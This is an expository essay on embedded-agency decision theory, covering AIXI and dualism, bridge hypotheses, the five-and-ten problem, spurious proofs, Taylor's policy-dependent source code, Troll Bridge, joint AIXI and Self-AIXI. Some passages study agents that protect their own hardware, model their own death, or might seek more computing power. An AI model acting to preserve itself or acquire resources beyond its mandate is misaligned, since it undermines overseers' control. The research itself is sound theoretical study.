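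For a program, the comparison with the assistant is nearly literal. Its designer can include a component that predicts the program's actions, and can decide whether to pass its predictions to the component that chooses. Lacking such a predictor does not by itself make a dualist incoherent. But even Levi lets an agent predict its future choices the way it predicts other people's. A dualist that plans ahead must predict its later actions, and these predictions must allow for the possibility that something will change its program.

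### Knowing which physical system it is

Suppose a robot has its full source code and a detailed map of the factory it is in. The map shows two robots of the same model, one in the loading bay and one beside a furnace. The robot can't work out from the code and the map which of the two it is, so it doesn't know whether it should move away from the furnace.

Bensinger's bridge hypotheses fill this gap by linking an agent's sensations to the physical world. In his example, Cai is an agent in a world of coloured tiles. Cai might suppose that the colours it experiences correspond to the states of a sensor on the left side of its body, and that its decisions control a motor on the right. Cai then has a reason to protect the sensor, because its actions would no longer fit its surroundings if the sensor were lost. Cai can have these beliefs without a complete model of itself.

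A bridge hypothesis can also cover the end of experience, such as the colours stopping if an anvil crushes the sensor. Bensinger argues that a Cartesian version of Cai could not form this hypothesis, because it assumes it is exchanging symbols with a separate environment. It might expect to go on seeing colours after the tiles that make up its brain had completely changed, because no pattern of colours represents the absence of colour.

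AIXI has something like half of a bridge hypothesis. Each of its environment programs must produce percepts, so a program that simulates a physical world must also specify where in that world the percepts come from. But none of these programs has to link the agent's calculations to any object in the world.

AIXI may also be able to represent its own death. Some of its environment programs stop producing percepts, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die, so a total of 0.9 means a 10% chance of dying.

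If death is treated as a reward of zero forever, how the agent values it depends on the reward scale. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best if they range from −1 to 0. *AIXI with general utility functions* accepts that the agent's probabilities can sum to less than one, but finds insufficient justification for interpreting the shortfall as a chance of death.

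### Learning about its own computer as an external object

A defender of the dualist can reply that an agent doesn't need a special theory of itself to protect its hardware. It can study its computer like any other physical object. If its camera images disappear whenever someone unplugs a certain box, it can learn that the box matters. People believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly got along fine. According to Cole Wyeth, who wrote *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* with Hutter, Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head.

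One objection is that people avoid injury largely because it hurts, and those who cannot feel pain often injure themselves severely. Wyeth answers that designers could give a robot a similar signal by lowering its reward whenever its body is at risk. AIXI could learn to avoid the signal long before it learned what caused it.

Christiano's post raises a different problem that gets worse as the agent learns more about its computer. He imagines an approximation of AIXI running inside an indestructible box, with one wire for input and one for output. The agent has worked out the laws of physics and compares two models of its situation. In the control model, the agent's outputs set the signals on the output wire, and everything else follows physical law. In the physics model, everything, including the computer, follows physical law, and the agent's outputs make no difference.

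Both models predict the agent's percepts perfectly, since the computer sends the agent's outputs along the wire. But the physics model is shorter because it does not have to specify the output wire. If specifying the wire takes 10,000 bits, the physics model gets $2^{10{,}000}$ times as much weight.

This would not matter if these were the only two models, because the physics model predicts the same reward for every action, so the agent's choice would depend only on the control model. But Christiano worries about models of intermediate length. In one of them, the agent's outputs have no effect unless it sends a particular sequence of 19 digits, which brings a large reward. This model is far shorter than the control model, so the agent tries the sequence. When no reward comes, it tries another. Christiano concludes that the agent's behaviour would be almost entirely arbitrary.

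A reader objected that every model that rewards a sequence has an equally long counterpart that penalises it, so the two cancel out. Christiano had considered this possibility and thought it very unlikely. The cancellation would also have to be nearly exact, because these models together outweigh the control model by an enormous factor.

Wyeth objected that AIXI receives its actions as free inputs and doesn't have to predict them, so the argument applies mainly to agents whose actions can be corrupted, or to versions of AIXI that predict their own actions. But the control model must still specify the wire that carries the agent's actions, even if it need not predict them, and this accounts for the extra 10,000 bits. Wyeth also pointed out that models in which the environment computes the agent's actions should cancel out of its decisions. That deals with the physics model but not with the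 model that rewards a special sequence.

Christiano describes how an approximate agent might escape. It cannot simulate its own computer in full, so it can check only a few of the physics model's predictions about the output wire. It can easily check that the wire carries its own outputs, which favours the control model. But he considers this protection fragile, because an agent that could observe its own hardware would probably lose it. The defence of the dualist recommends this kind of observation.

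### Two ways to improve the defence

In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov described a hypothesis that would serve the agent much better. It is an environment program that contains both a description of the world and the agent's own program. Given a possible output, the environment program computes what would happen in the world on the logical assumption that the agent's program returns that output. The agent's actual percepts would never contradict this hypothesis, so the agent could keep believing it. An agent that gave this hypothesis most of the weight would act as if it used UDT.

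Against FairBot, such a hypothesis, if it worked as intended, would predict a payoff of 2 for returning C and 1 for returning D. The dualist would then cooperate, even though its theory still treats only its actions as choices. Nesov claimed only that some history of training probably leads AIXI to this hypothesis, not that AIXI would reach it unaided. Christiano doubted that training could lead it there. An agent that always defects also gets no evidence about what the hypothesis predicts for cooperation. And the hypothesis already contains a method for working out what follows from a false assumption about a program's output, which is the hardest part of the problem.

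Wyeth's proposal, which is more modest and comes with a proof, concerns interference with the agent's actions. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for lifting a box and 0 for dropping it, and a magnet near one workbench makes it drop the box in three of ten attempts. Ordinary AIXI records the actions that actually occurred, so after such an accident its history shows that it dropped the box. It treats this as a bad choice and learns nothing about the magnet. Wyeth compares AIXI to someone who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller.

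The modified agent ignores the record of past actions and uses its past percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen at each step. In this case it finds that it chose to lift the box near the magnet and then saw the box fall. For this agent, lifting at that workbench earns 0.7 on average, so it prefers to work elsewhere.

Let $\mu$ be the original environment, and let $f$ give the probability that interference turns an intended action into a different one. Let $\mu_f$ be an environment that includes this interference in its own rules. Wyeth proves that the modified agent earns exactly as much in $\mu$, with its actions corrupted according to $f$, as ordinary AIXI earns in $\mu_f$ with its actions intact. He concludes that the modified agent deals optimally with any computable interference.

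He then argues informally that such an agent could learn to avoid the anvil. Before giving it powerful limbs, engineers would interfere with its computer in small, harmless ways while it watched its own movements. It would learn how physical events in the computer change its body's behavior, and could infer that a falling anvil would change that behavior permanently. It could do this without believing that its choices depend on the computer.

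The proof assumes that the agent calculates its best actions perfectly. A real machine would only approximate them, and as it gained computing power it might regard its own earlier mistakes as interference. Wyeth could not prove whether this would lead it to seek more computing power. He agreed with a commenter that an agent may find the effects of an upgrade harder to predict than the effects of damage, because it cannot work out what a much more capable version of itself would do.

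The agent also cannot simply treat its code as one more thing to act on. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* points out that connecting AIXI*tl*'s output channel to its source code produces an agent that is no longer AIXI*tl*. One reader replied that it would still be AIXI*tl* for the first step, but would wrongly assume that its output could not change its code. The reader expected the agent's first replacement for its own code to be useless.

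The defence therefore works where the computer matters as a physical machine. A dualist can learn that damaging a certain object will change what its body does or end its rewards, at least if its designers guide it early on. But in Wyeth's result, the environment $\mu$ still responds only to the actions that occur, whereas FairBot and Newcomb's predictor respond to the agent's program. They don't interfere with the program, so the agent's actions always match its intentions and the modified agent has nothing unusual to notice. It may know every detail of its computer and still treat the opponent's move as fixed.

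### What the agent could do otherwise

A dualist agent considers its alternatives simply by varying its action, holding everything else fixed, and comparing the results. This is consistent as long as the agent's beliefs leave open which action it will take.

The account has a problem once the agent also has a complete description of its program. If `Compare` had its own source code and knew the payoffs, it could prove that it returns D, because the test in its code always succeeds. To consider cooperating, it would have to suppose that it returns C, which contradicts what it has proved. Anything follows from a contradiction, including both that cooperating earns a million and that it earns nothing.

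The agent could avoid the contradiction by not working out what its code returns until it has decided. It could also suppose that it is running a different program. Or it could keep believing it has that code and find a way to reason about a fixed program returning something it does not return. Each choice affects what the agent should expect from an opponent that has read its program.

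## The action not taken, and source code that depends on policy

Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that studies physics, learns that it is a machine, and reads its own source code, A. The robot can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed before the choice, and A returns X. But the robot remembers that it seemed able to take Y, and it wants to know what would have happened if it had taken Y.

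Its reasoning ends in a contradiction:

1. The robot's program is A, which is deterministic.
2. Before choosing, the robot had made certain observations, including that its program is A. Call these observations *o*.
3. Given *o*, A returns X. This is a mathematical fact, like the product of two numbers, so it holds in every possible world.
4. The robot could have taken Y instead.
5. If so, there is a possible world with the same laws of physics in which the robot takes Y.
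6. In that world the robot still observes *o* and still runs A, so A returns Y given *o*.
7. By steps 3 and 6, A returns both X and Y in that world, which is impossible.

The supposed world changes the robot's action but keeps its program. A logical counterfactual is a supposition of this kind, in which a fixed program returns something other than what it does return. Taylor rejects such suppositions and describes two alternatives:

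| Response | What it gives up | What the robot supposes when it considers Y |
|---|---|---|
| Logical counterfactuals | The rule that anything follows from a contradiction | A returns Y |
| Counterfactual nonrealism | Step 5 | Before acting, that A may turn out to return Y; afterwards, nothing |
| Policy-dependent source code | Step 6 | The robot's program is a different text, B |

One reader of Taylor's post denied there was a problem, arguing that people often work out what a program would return for an input it never receives, and that such a hypothesis is internally consistent even though it differs from what happened. Taylor replied that the robot's case is different because the input stays the same. Anyone can deduce from the text of A that it returns X given *o*, without watching the robot act.

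### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that is still deciding has the same difficulty if, like `Compare`, it can work out its action in advance. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about the money.

Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent that searches for proofs can end up with the smaller note. In slightly adapted form, the agent and its world are these two programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

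```
def universe():
    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
    else:
        return 5

def agent():
    search for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form
        "if agent() returns 5, then universe() returns x, and
         if agent() returns 10, then universe() returns y"
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The agent may not take the $10, even though the world pays 10 for that note and 5 for the other, because it looks for material conditionals. A material conditional "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false.

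Let S be the statement "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0". The second half looks plainly wrong. With a long enough search, the agent proves it anyway:

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent then has a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so it returns 5.
3. The universe returns 5, which makes the first half of S true.
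4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its condition is false.
5. So if S has such a proof, S is true. The agent can establish this much from the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, which also made two FairBots cooperate, S therefore has a proof.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid and S is true, but only because the agent takes the $5. The agent would not find a mistake by thinking longer, and since it never takes the $10, it would not learn otherwise from experience.

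This agent is slightly contrived, because it takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. A less contrived agent could look for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and act on the first one it finds. It would take the $10, since the proof that each note pays its face value is very short. But if someone replaces the universe with an equivalent program whose behaviour is harder to work out, the face-value proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

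Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for agents of this type. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) gives a more direct example, in which the agent receives a proof from outside. If the proof is valid and concludes that some action is best, the agent takes that action. A malicious supplier can give the agent a valid but spurious proof for a bad action, and the agent makes the proof's conclusion true by acting on it. Checking the proof for errors does not protect the agent, because the proof contains none.

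### Why uncertainty and exploration do not cure it

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof within that 95%. This is their answer to the objection that no real agent is certain what it will do, since a computer, for instance, may fail even if its program is known exactly.

Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it expects to be malfunctioning and to do other harmful things, so it goes left even if the right path is better.

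Another remedy is to have the agent occasionally try each action at random times it can't predict. The agent would then sometimes take the $10 and learn what the note is worth. But taking an action unpredictably may have different effects from taking it as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft but would not hire a guard who steals deliberately. The applicant would therefore learn from its random thefts that stealing is profitable, even though a policy of stealing would keep it from being hired.

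A dualist agent such as AIXI avoids the five-and-ten problem because it treats its action as a free input. According to Demski and Garrabrant, anyone who describes a decision problem from outside does much the same by dividing the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where different agents can go. This makes it easy to see that the agent should take the $10, but an agent inside the world cannot observe where the hole is.

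A commenter on cousin_it's post proposed making this division inside the agent, by withholding its source code and treating its output as an unknown variable. The reply was that the agent needs to recognise its own program to check statements about what follows from its output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is already described as predicting "you". If the description instead gave the predictor's full wiring, the agent would have to find itself there, and without its own code it would not know what to look for.

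### Supposing that a program returns something else

Someone who accepts logical counterfactuals keeps the robot's program fixed and looks for a way to reason about A returning Y. Functional decision theory needs something like this to compare different outputs of one fixed function. Taylor objects that nobody has given a good account of such reasoning. She also thinks that in one sense nobody could, because the supposed world contains a contradiction, which the robot will reach if it reasons for long enough.

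People seem able to reason about actions they know they won't take. Someone who knows they will take the $10 can still say that taking the $5 would leave them with $5. They may also believe something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5, but this is harmless because they still take the $10. An artificial agent may instead hold an absurd belief about the better option, such as S. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people must be doing something that researchers don't yet understand.

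The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several theories of ordinary counterfactuals, including analyses based on conditional probabilities and on causal models. Conditional probabilities in the usual sense, which EDT uses in Newcomb's problem, don't help an agent that is already certain it will take the $5. Causal models let the agent set its action by intervention, but its program still determines that action.

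A commenter on Taylor's post explained the choice with a broken vase. Suppose we know that a vase broke and that the floor is wet, and ask whether the floor would be dry if the vase had not broken. We could add "the vase did not break" to what we know and hope to reason sensibly despite the contradiction. Or we could first delete "the vase broke", along with anything that implies it. Pearl's causal models take the second approach, which avoids the contradiction but requires deciding what else to delete. In the robot's case, "A returns X" follows from the text of A and the rules of computation, so we would also have to delete one of these.

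Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could be used to identify the consequences of a supposition without deletions. Roughly, a conclusion would count as a consequence if its proof from the supposition was much shorter than any proof that the supposition was false. In the five-and-ten problem, proving "the universe returns 10" from "the agent returns 10" takes a line or two, whereas refuting "the agent returns 10" could require following the agent's whole search.

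*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which this test fails. Action 1 has a payoff of 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it is not, and any other action has a payoff of 5. For a suitable agent, there is a short proof that taking action 1 leads to a payoff of 0. But choosing an action cannot make PA inconsistent, so we would not ordinarily call that payoff a result of the choice.

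### Counterfactual nonrealism

Taylor's first alternative is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so both actions are possible as far as it can tell. It can work out what follows from taking X or Y and choose the action with the highest guaranteed expected payoff.

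These are ordinary conditionals about an unknown fact. Taylor illustrates the difference with President Kennedy's assassination. If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did, because Kennedy is dead. But it doesn't follow that if Oswald had not killed him, someone else would have. A nonrealist agent uses only conditionals of the first type, so it doesn't need a world in which A returns both X and Y.

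The conditionals stop being useful once the agent knows what it does. Suppose an agent takes the $5, and an observer who has read its code wants to say that it chose badly. The observer can prove that if the agent took the $10, it received $10, but can also prove that if it took the $10, it received nothing, or a million dollars. Taylor saw this as the main weakness of nonrealism, because one agent then has difficulty judging another's choice. A reader replied that the agent that knows more is more right, but here the observer knows more and has less useful conditionals.

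Spurious proofs are another problem, because a nonrealist agent that becomes sure of its action too early can prove anything about the alternatives. The usual remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take some action immediately takes a different one. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent therefore cannot prove in advance what it will do.

Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author, wrote in the comments that he had recently moved somewhat away from nonrealism, and he disagreed with much of the post. He thought a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead of material conditionals, provided that the agent treats those probabilities as basic and doesn't calculate them by division. The agent could then have a definite expectation for an action even if it gives that action probability zero. Demski claimed that an EDT-like agent could solve the five-and-ten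 problem this way.

### A different policy means a different program

Policy-dependent source code, Taylor's other alternative, starts from the fact that a deterministic program computes only one policy. If the robot had responded to *o* with Y, its policy would have been different, so its program could not have been A. If its program had instead been B, the robot would have read B when it examined its code. But the robot's original question assumes that it could change its response to reading A and still read A.

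Let $\text{code}(\pi)$ be the program the robot would have if its policy were $\pi$. If the robot reads its code accurately and then acts, its action is

$$a = \pi(\text{code}(\pi))$$

The policy determines both what the robot reads and how it responds. Suppose A returns X whatever it reads, and B returns Y whatever it reads. Under the policy "always X", the robot reads A and takes X. Under "always Y", it reads B and takes Y.

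Neither A nor B computes the policy "take Y after reading A, and X after reading anything else", so a robot with this policy would need a third program, C. It would then read C and take X. So although the robot plans to take Y after reading A, it never reads A and never takes Y. The robot's action depends on its whole policy, including its responses to texts it doesn't read.

Most models of agents assume that what an agent observes depends only on its earlier actions. Taylor calls this assumption linear interactive causality. Her proposal conflicts with it, because the first thing the robot reads depends on how it would respond to reading it. The text is therefore policy-dependent, like the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. When another commenter made a similar comparison, Taylor agreed that learning "my source code is A" is much like learning that a predictor expects the agent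 to do whatever A returns.

Under this proposal, the robot works out which program it would turn out to have had, rather than rewriting itself, just as an agent in Newcomb's problem works out what the box would turn out to contain. Because the supposition covers a whole policy, Taylor considers updateless decision theory a natural fit. She intends the agent to learn from logical reasoning in the usual way but to choose its policy without taking its observations as given.

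Tying the policy to the code lets the agent take into account that FairBot's move depends on its own, which the dualist could not do. When the agent considers cooperating, it supposes that its program cooperates, so it expects FairBot to cooperate too. When it considers defecting, it supposes that its program defects, so it expects FairBot to defect. It cooperates because mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1.

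Taylor also argues that the proposal removes spurious proofs. In such a proof, the agent first shows that its program returns one action, then uses this fact to prove something absurd about the other. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent may still prove that A returns 5. But when it considers taking the $10, it supposes that its program is not A, so the fact that A returns 5 creates no contradiction. The agent can put the other program in its own place in the universe, find that the universe returns 10, and take the $10. Taylor concludes that the agent no longer needs the chicken rule.

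The argument assumes that the robot reads its code correctly. One commenter pointed out that someone might have a reason to show it the wrong text. If the robot can read A while running B, then it can read A and take Y, so its plan for that case matters again. The contradiction still doesn't come back, because B is the program that returns Y.

### Which other program to suppose

For any policy, there are many programs the robot might have had. A commenter objected that if nothing determines which program to suppose, there is still no definite answer to what would have happened. Taylor agreed that the choice is underdetermined, but replied that it doesn't matter in most decision problems and that in others one can assume a family of programs. She acknowledged that this leaves theoretical difficulties.

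Which program an agent imagines itself to be matters whenever the environment responds to the program as well as the policy. Suppose that `Compare`, a five-line program that defects, plays against `LineCounter`, which cooperates only with programs of three lines or fewer. `Compare` earns 1. To evaluate cooperating, it might imagine that its third-to-last line says `return C` instead of `return D`. The edited program still has five lines, so `LineCounter` defects and the edited program earns 0, which makes cooperation look worse than defection. `Compare` might instead imagine that it is a two-line program that always returns C. That program would earn 2, which makes cooperation look better.

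Another commenter suggested the smallest possible edit, in which the robot supposes that its program is A′, identical to A except that it returns Y in the present situation. The suggestion comes from Pearl's method of comparing the actual world with a copy that differs in one respect, and the commenter had helped extend this method to models written as programs. Taylor welcomed it as one specific version of her proposal.

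A minimal edit gives a definite answer, but it may not be the relevant one. A programmer who wanted a robot to take Y probably wouldn't write A and then add a single exception. The exception may also affect how others respond to the program. A program whose reasoning leads to Y would be a more plausible alternative, but the more a program differs from A, the more the world it comes from is likely to differ from ours.

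### Differences in the past

If the robot had been running B, its programmers would have written B. Something must have led them to write it, and that must have had a cause too. Demski objected that the proposal therefore only moves the contradiction back, from the robot's program to the process that produced it. Taylor accepted that the supposition has implications for the past, but not that they lead to a contradiction. Eventually the difference would come down to other random events, other initial conditions, other laws of physics, or a different place for the robot in the world. Each is logically possible, unlike A returning Y.

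Demski then argued that worlds changed this much would be a poor guide to action. He imagines an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, with $10 always on the left and $5 on the right. After many rounds, its program reliably goes left. To consider going right, it must suppose a program that still goes right after that experience. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where this problem is very rare and going right usually pays $100. If so, the agent would go right and get $5.

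Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have a similar problem. Suppose the agent's program is known to maximise a certain quantity, and going left obviously maximises it. If the agent goes right, we might conclude that it is maximising something else or that it isn't a maximiser at all. Someone who uses logical counterfactuals must instead suppose that going right does maximise the original quantity, which Taylor finds the strangest of these possibilities.

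Demski didn't think this met his objection. He was concerned less about how strange the supposed world was than about whether its payoffs were relevant to the decision. To show the danger, he described a series of "exception" selves. The program of the $N$th one contains a special instruction to go right if at least $N$ rounds have passed and it has gone right in at most $1/N$ of them. If 10% of the worlds that produce such programs pay far more than the real world ever could, we should expect about one of the first ten exceptions to live in one of those worlds.

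Some invented figures show how this could mislead the agent. Let going right pay 1,000 in 10% of the exceptional worlds and 5 in the rest. Its expected payoff is then

$$0.1 \times 1{,}000 + 0.9 \times 5 = 104.5$$

Going left yields only 10, so the agent goes right and receives 5. Once it has gone right in more than a tenth of the rounds, the exception no longer applies and it goes left again. When the share of right turns falls back to a tenth, the exception looks attractive again. The agent therefore never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time, and it averages about 9.5 per round instead of a possible 10. Demski describes the agent as imitating a lucky program because doing anything else would prove that it is not that program.

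Demski said he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason. The example needs a particular connection between exceptional programs and high payoffs, and Taylor had not specified a decision procedure or a set of worlds that would rule it in or out. But the agent makes a recognisable mistake: it chooses an action for what the action would reveal about its circumstances, like an agent that gives up smoking because smokers tend to have a harmful lesion. Taylor herself compared it to the smoking lesion and expected her proposal to have a lot in common with EDT.

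She also suggested separating two meanings of an agent's utility function. One is what the agent thinks it is trying to maximise, and the other is what its behaviour actually maximises. An agent can use the first to choose while considering policies under which the second would differ. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this explanation but still expected it to fail in his example.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* makes a related distinction between asking which decision maximises utility and asking which decision does so for a utility maximiser. On this account, an outside observer can compare every kind of agent, while an agent that considers its own decision with full knowledge of its code should search only among programs that maximise utility. This would exclude Demski's exceptional programs. But in a simple case like the five-and-ten problem, it would also exclude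 every program that takes the $5, leaving the agent with nothing to compare.

### The Troll Bridge problem

Demski also asked what Taylor's proposal would do in the Troll Bridge problem. He describes the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. A safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying off the bridge 0. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

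The agent looks for proofs in PA of what each action would earn and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. If it can prove nothing better about crossing, it stays off the bridge. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", and suppose that I do cross.
2. I cross only if PA has also proved that crossing earns more than −10.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an action I take, so PA is inconsistent.
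4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", then that statement is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the statement, and I should stay off the bridge.

Not crossing may be a reasonable choice for an agent that acts only on proofs, since PA cannot prove its own consistency. But the agent is oddly certain that crossing would end badly, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

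In another version, the agent weighs probabilities and uses a form of the chicken rule, crossing at once if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll treats that as a dumb reason to cross. A similar proof convinces the agent that crossing leads to an explosion, however unlikely it considers an inconsistency. Even if an explosion lost the agent only 0.000001 and a safe crossing gained it 10, it would not cross. A version that learns from experience might cross safely for a long time, find the proof one day, and never cross again.

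A commenter on *Troll Bridge* found the reasoning sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Demski compared this reasoning to a chess player rejecting a move because only a mad player would make it. The player needs to work out what the move leads to before calling it mad, because otherwise a good move could look mad only because the player avoids it.

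The chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but here it lets the troll trap the agent. An agent with policy-dependent source code doesn't need the rule, so this version of the trap does not apply to it directly. Taylor answered that the outcome depends on how the agent chooses the program it supposes it is running. She called many ways of choosing "stupid", and a troll could punish them. The minimal edit is an obvious candidate for a stupid choice, since A′ crosses the bridge only because an instruction was inserted to make it cross. A program that crosses because it expects to reach the other side might be safe, but then the agent needs a rule for supposing that program instead of A′.

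Demski's chess example also counts against the proposal more generally. An agent that considers an unusual action by asking what sort of program would take it is doing what he warns the chess player against. The answer may be harmless in ordinary cases, such as when the $10 note is worth $10 whichever program takes it. It becomes a problem when the unusual program changes what the agent expects from the rest of the world, as with the exceptional selves.

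### Taylor's return to nonrealism and Demski's compromise

Taylor argued that policy-dependent source code was more promising than logical counterfactuals because no contradiction ruled it out, but she never claimed it was a finished theory. She later moved back towards nonrealism, after modelling the five-and-ten problem in linear logic, a system in which using an assumption can use it up. For example, a dollar spent on a chocolate bar from a vending machine cannot also buy chewing gum.

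In her model, the agent has a single "start" that it can turn into either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it can construct a plan for each before acting. Once it takes a note, it receives a token recording which one it took, and it needs this token to infer that its program returned that action. It can believe that its choice will match what its program returns, but it cannot use this belief to work out its choice in advance. So it can consider both notes without supposing a different program or a contradictory world.

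A commenter questioned how much the formalism adds, since its solution to the spurious-proof problem resembles earlier ones. Taylor had said the same about that part. She valued the model mainly because it lets an agent both have a choice and be a particular machine. The work made her less worried about nonrealism's difficulty with judging other agents, but she had become more worried that policy-dependent source code needs a collection of deterministic universes, one for each program the agent might have had, instead of a single universe. She later wrote that the proposal works less well than she thought when she published it.

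Demski developed a different approach in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He treats an agent's expectations about actions it might take as its own judgments, much as many philosophers treat probabilities, and looks for rules that keep them coherent. One rule is that if the agent expects a result from an action and then takes that action, the result must follow. So its expectations can be wrong, at least for the actions it takes.

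He also argues that these expectations should equal the ones the agent would have on learning that it had taken the action. If they differ, he claims, someone can offer the agent a series of bets that it will accept and that together guarantee it a loss. This seems to lead back to EDT and the Troll Bridge problem. To avoid this, Demski lets the two kinds of expectation agree in the real world but differ inside some hypothetical reasoning.

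At the bridge, the agent would expect a payoff of 10 from crossing. When it supposes that PA has proved crossing to be harmful, the payoff it would expect on learning that it had crossed falls to −10, but its separate estimate of the payoff from crossing can stay at 10. Under that supposition the agent therefore still crosses, and it does so without PA being inconsistent. The troll leaves the bridge alone, the argument from Löb's theorem fails, and both expectations remain at 10 in the real world. Demski had not yet constructed an agent whose expectations behave this way, and he left open which rules would make the two expectations agree in practice without forcing them to agree everywhere.

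## Agents that predict their own actions

Demski left open how to construct an agent whose expectations about its own actions follow his rules. A separate line of research makes one change to AIXI, which is already fully defined. AIXI treats its actions as free inputs and predicts only the percepts that follow. The newer agents have a single probability distribution over whole histories of actions and percepts, so they also predict their own actions.

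Predicting its own actions lets an agent learn about the world from what it does. Suppose it considers two descriptions of its situation equally likely. In one, it presses a button 80% of the time and a lamp in the next room is on. In the other, it presses the button 20% of the time and the lamp is off. The button is not connected to the lamp. After pressing the button, the agent gives the first description a probability of 0.8, so it expects to find the lamp on. AIXI would stay at 0.5, because its hypotheses don't predict its actions and so its actions are not evidence for or against them. The newer agents treat their actions as evidence, as EDT does, so they can cooperate where EDT does but also share its problem with the smoking lesion.

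### Joint AIXI

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies the most direct version, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI. Let $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$ be all the distributions over histories that a program can approximate from below, each with a positive initial weight $w_i$, and let $\xi$ be their weighted sum. Joint AIXI predicts the next percept by

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{t-1} a_t)}{\xi(h_{t-1} a_t)}\;\nu_i(e_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

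and then plans ahead as AIXI does. The fraction is the current weight of hypothesis $i$. It includes the probability that the hypothesis gave to the agent's actions, the latest one among them, so a hypothesis that expected those actions gains weight.

People had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter test it in an environment where the reward equals the last action, either 0 or 1. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the true sequence of rewards tends to zero. Under AIXI's model, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because one of its environment programs copies the action as the reward.

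No program can produce the troublesome sequence of actions. If one could, it could also produce the rewards, and the joint model would learn the whole history as it learns any other computable sequence.

Normalising the probabilities of the possible next percepts removes the failure. As with AIXI, these probabilities can add up to less than 1, and normalisation divides each by their sum. If the correct reward has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, normalisation raises the first to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, the normalised probability of the correct percept tends to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. The original model therefore did not come to assign a high probability to the wrong reward. The missing probability belonged to histories that stop, which Martin and colleagues would interpret as the agent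 expecting to die. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

The negative result also assumes the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter allow for this case because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is not computable enough to be among its own hypotheses, so it has no guarantee of learning to predict itself. But joint AIXI picks its actions to earn reward, and the best policy in the copying environment is to return 1 forever, a very simple sequence. Joint AIXI may never produce the actions that defeat it. Nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in ordinary environments.

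### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a different design, Self-AIXI, which has one set of hypotheses about the environment, as in AIXI, and another about the policy the agent might be following. Percepts change only the weights of the environments, and actions change only the weights of the policies. Self-AIXI would therefore learn something about its own policy from pressing the button, but nothing about the lamp.

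Self-AIXI uses its self-model to plan. It evaluates each action it could take now by assuming that it will afterwards behave as the self-model predicts, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Each choice improves a little on the behaviour the self-model predicted, and the self-model learns to predict these improved choices as they enter the history. Once it predicts an agent that plans one step ahead, using those predictions to choose the current action amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's.

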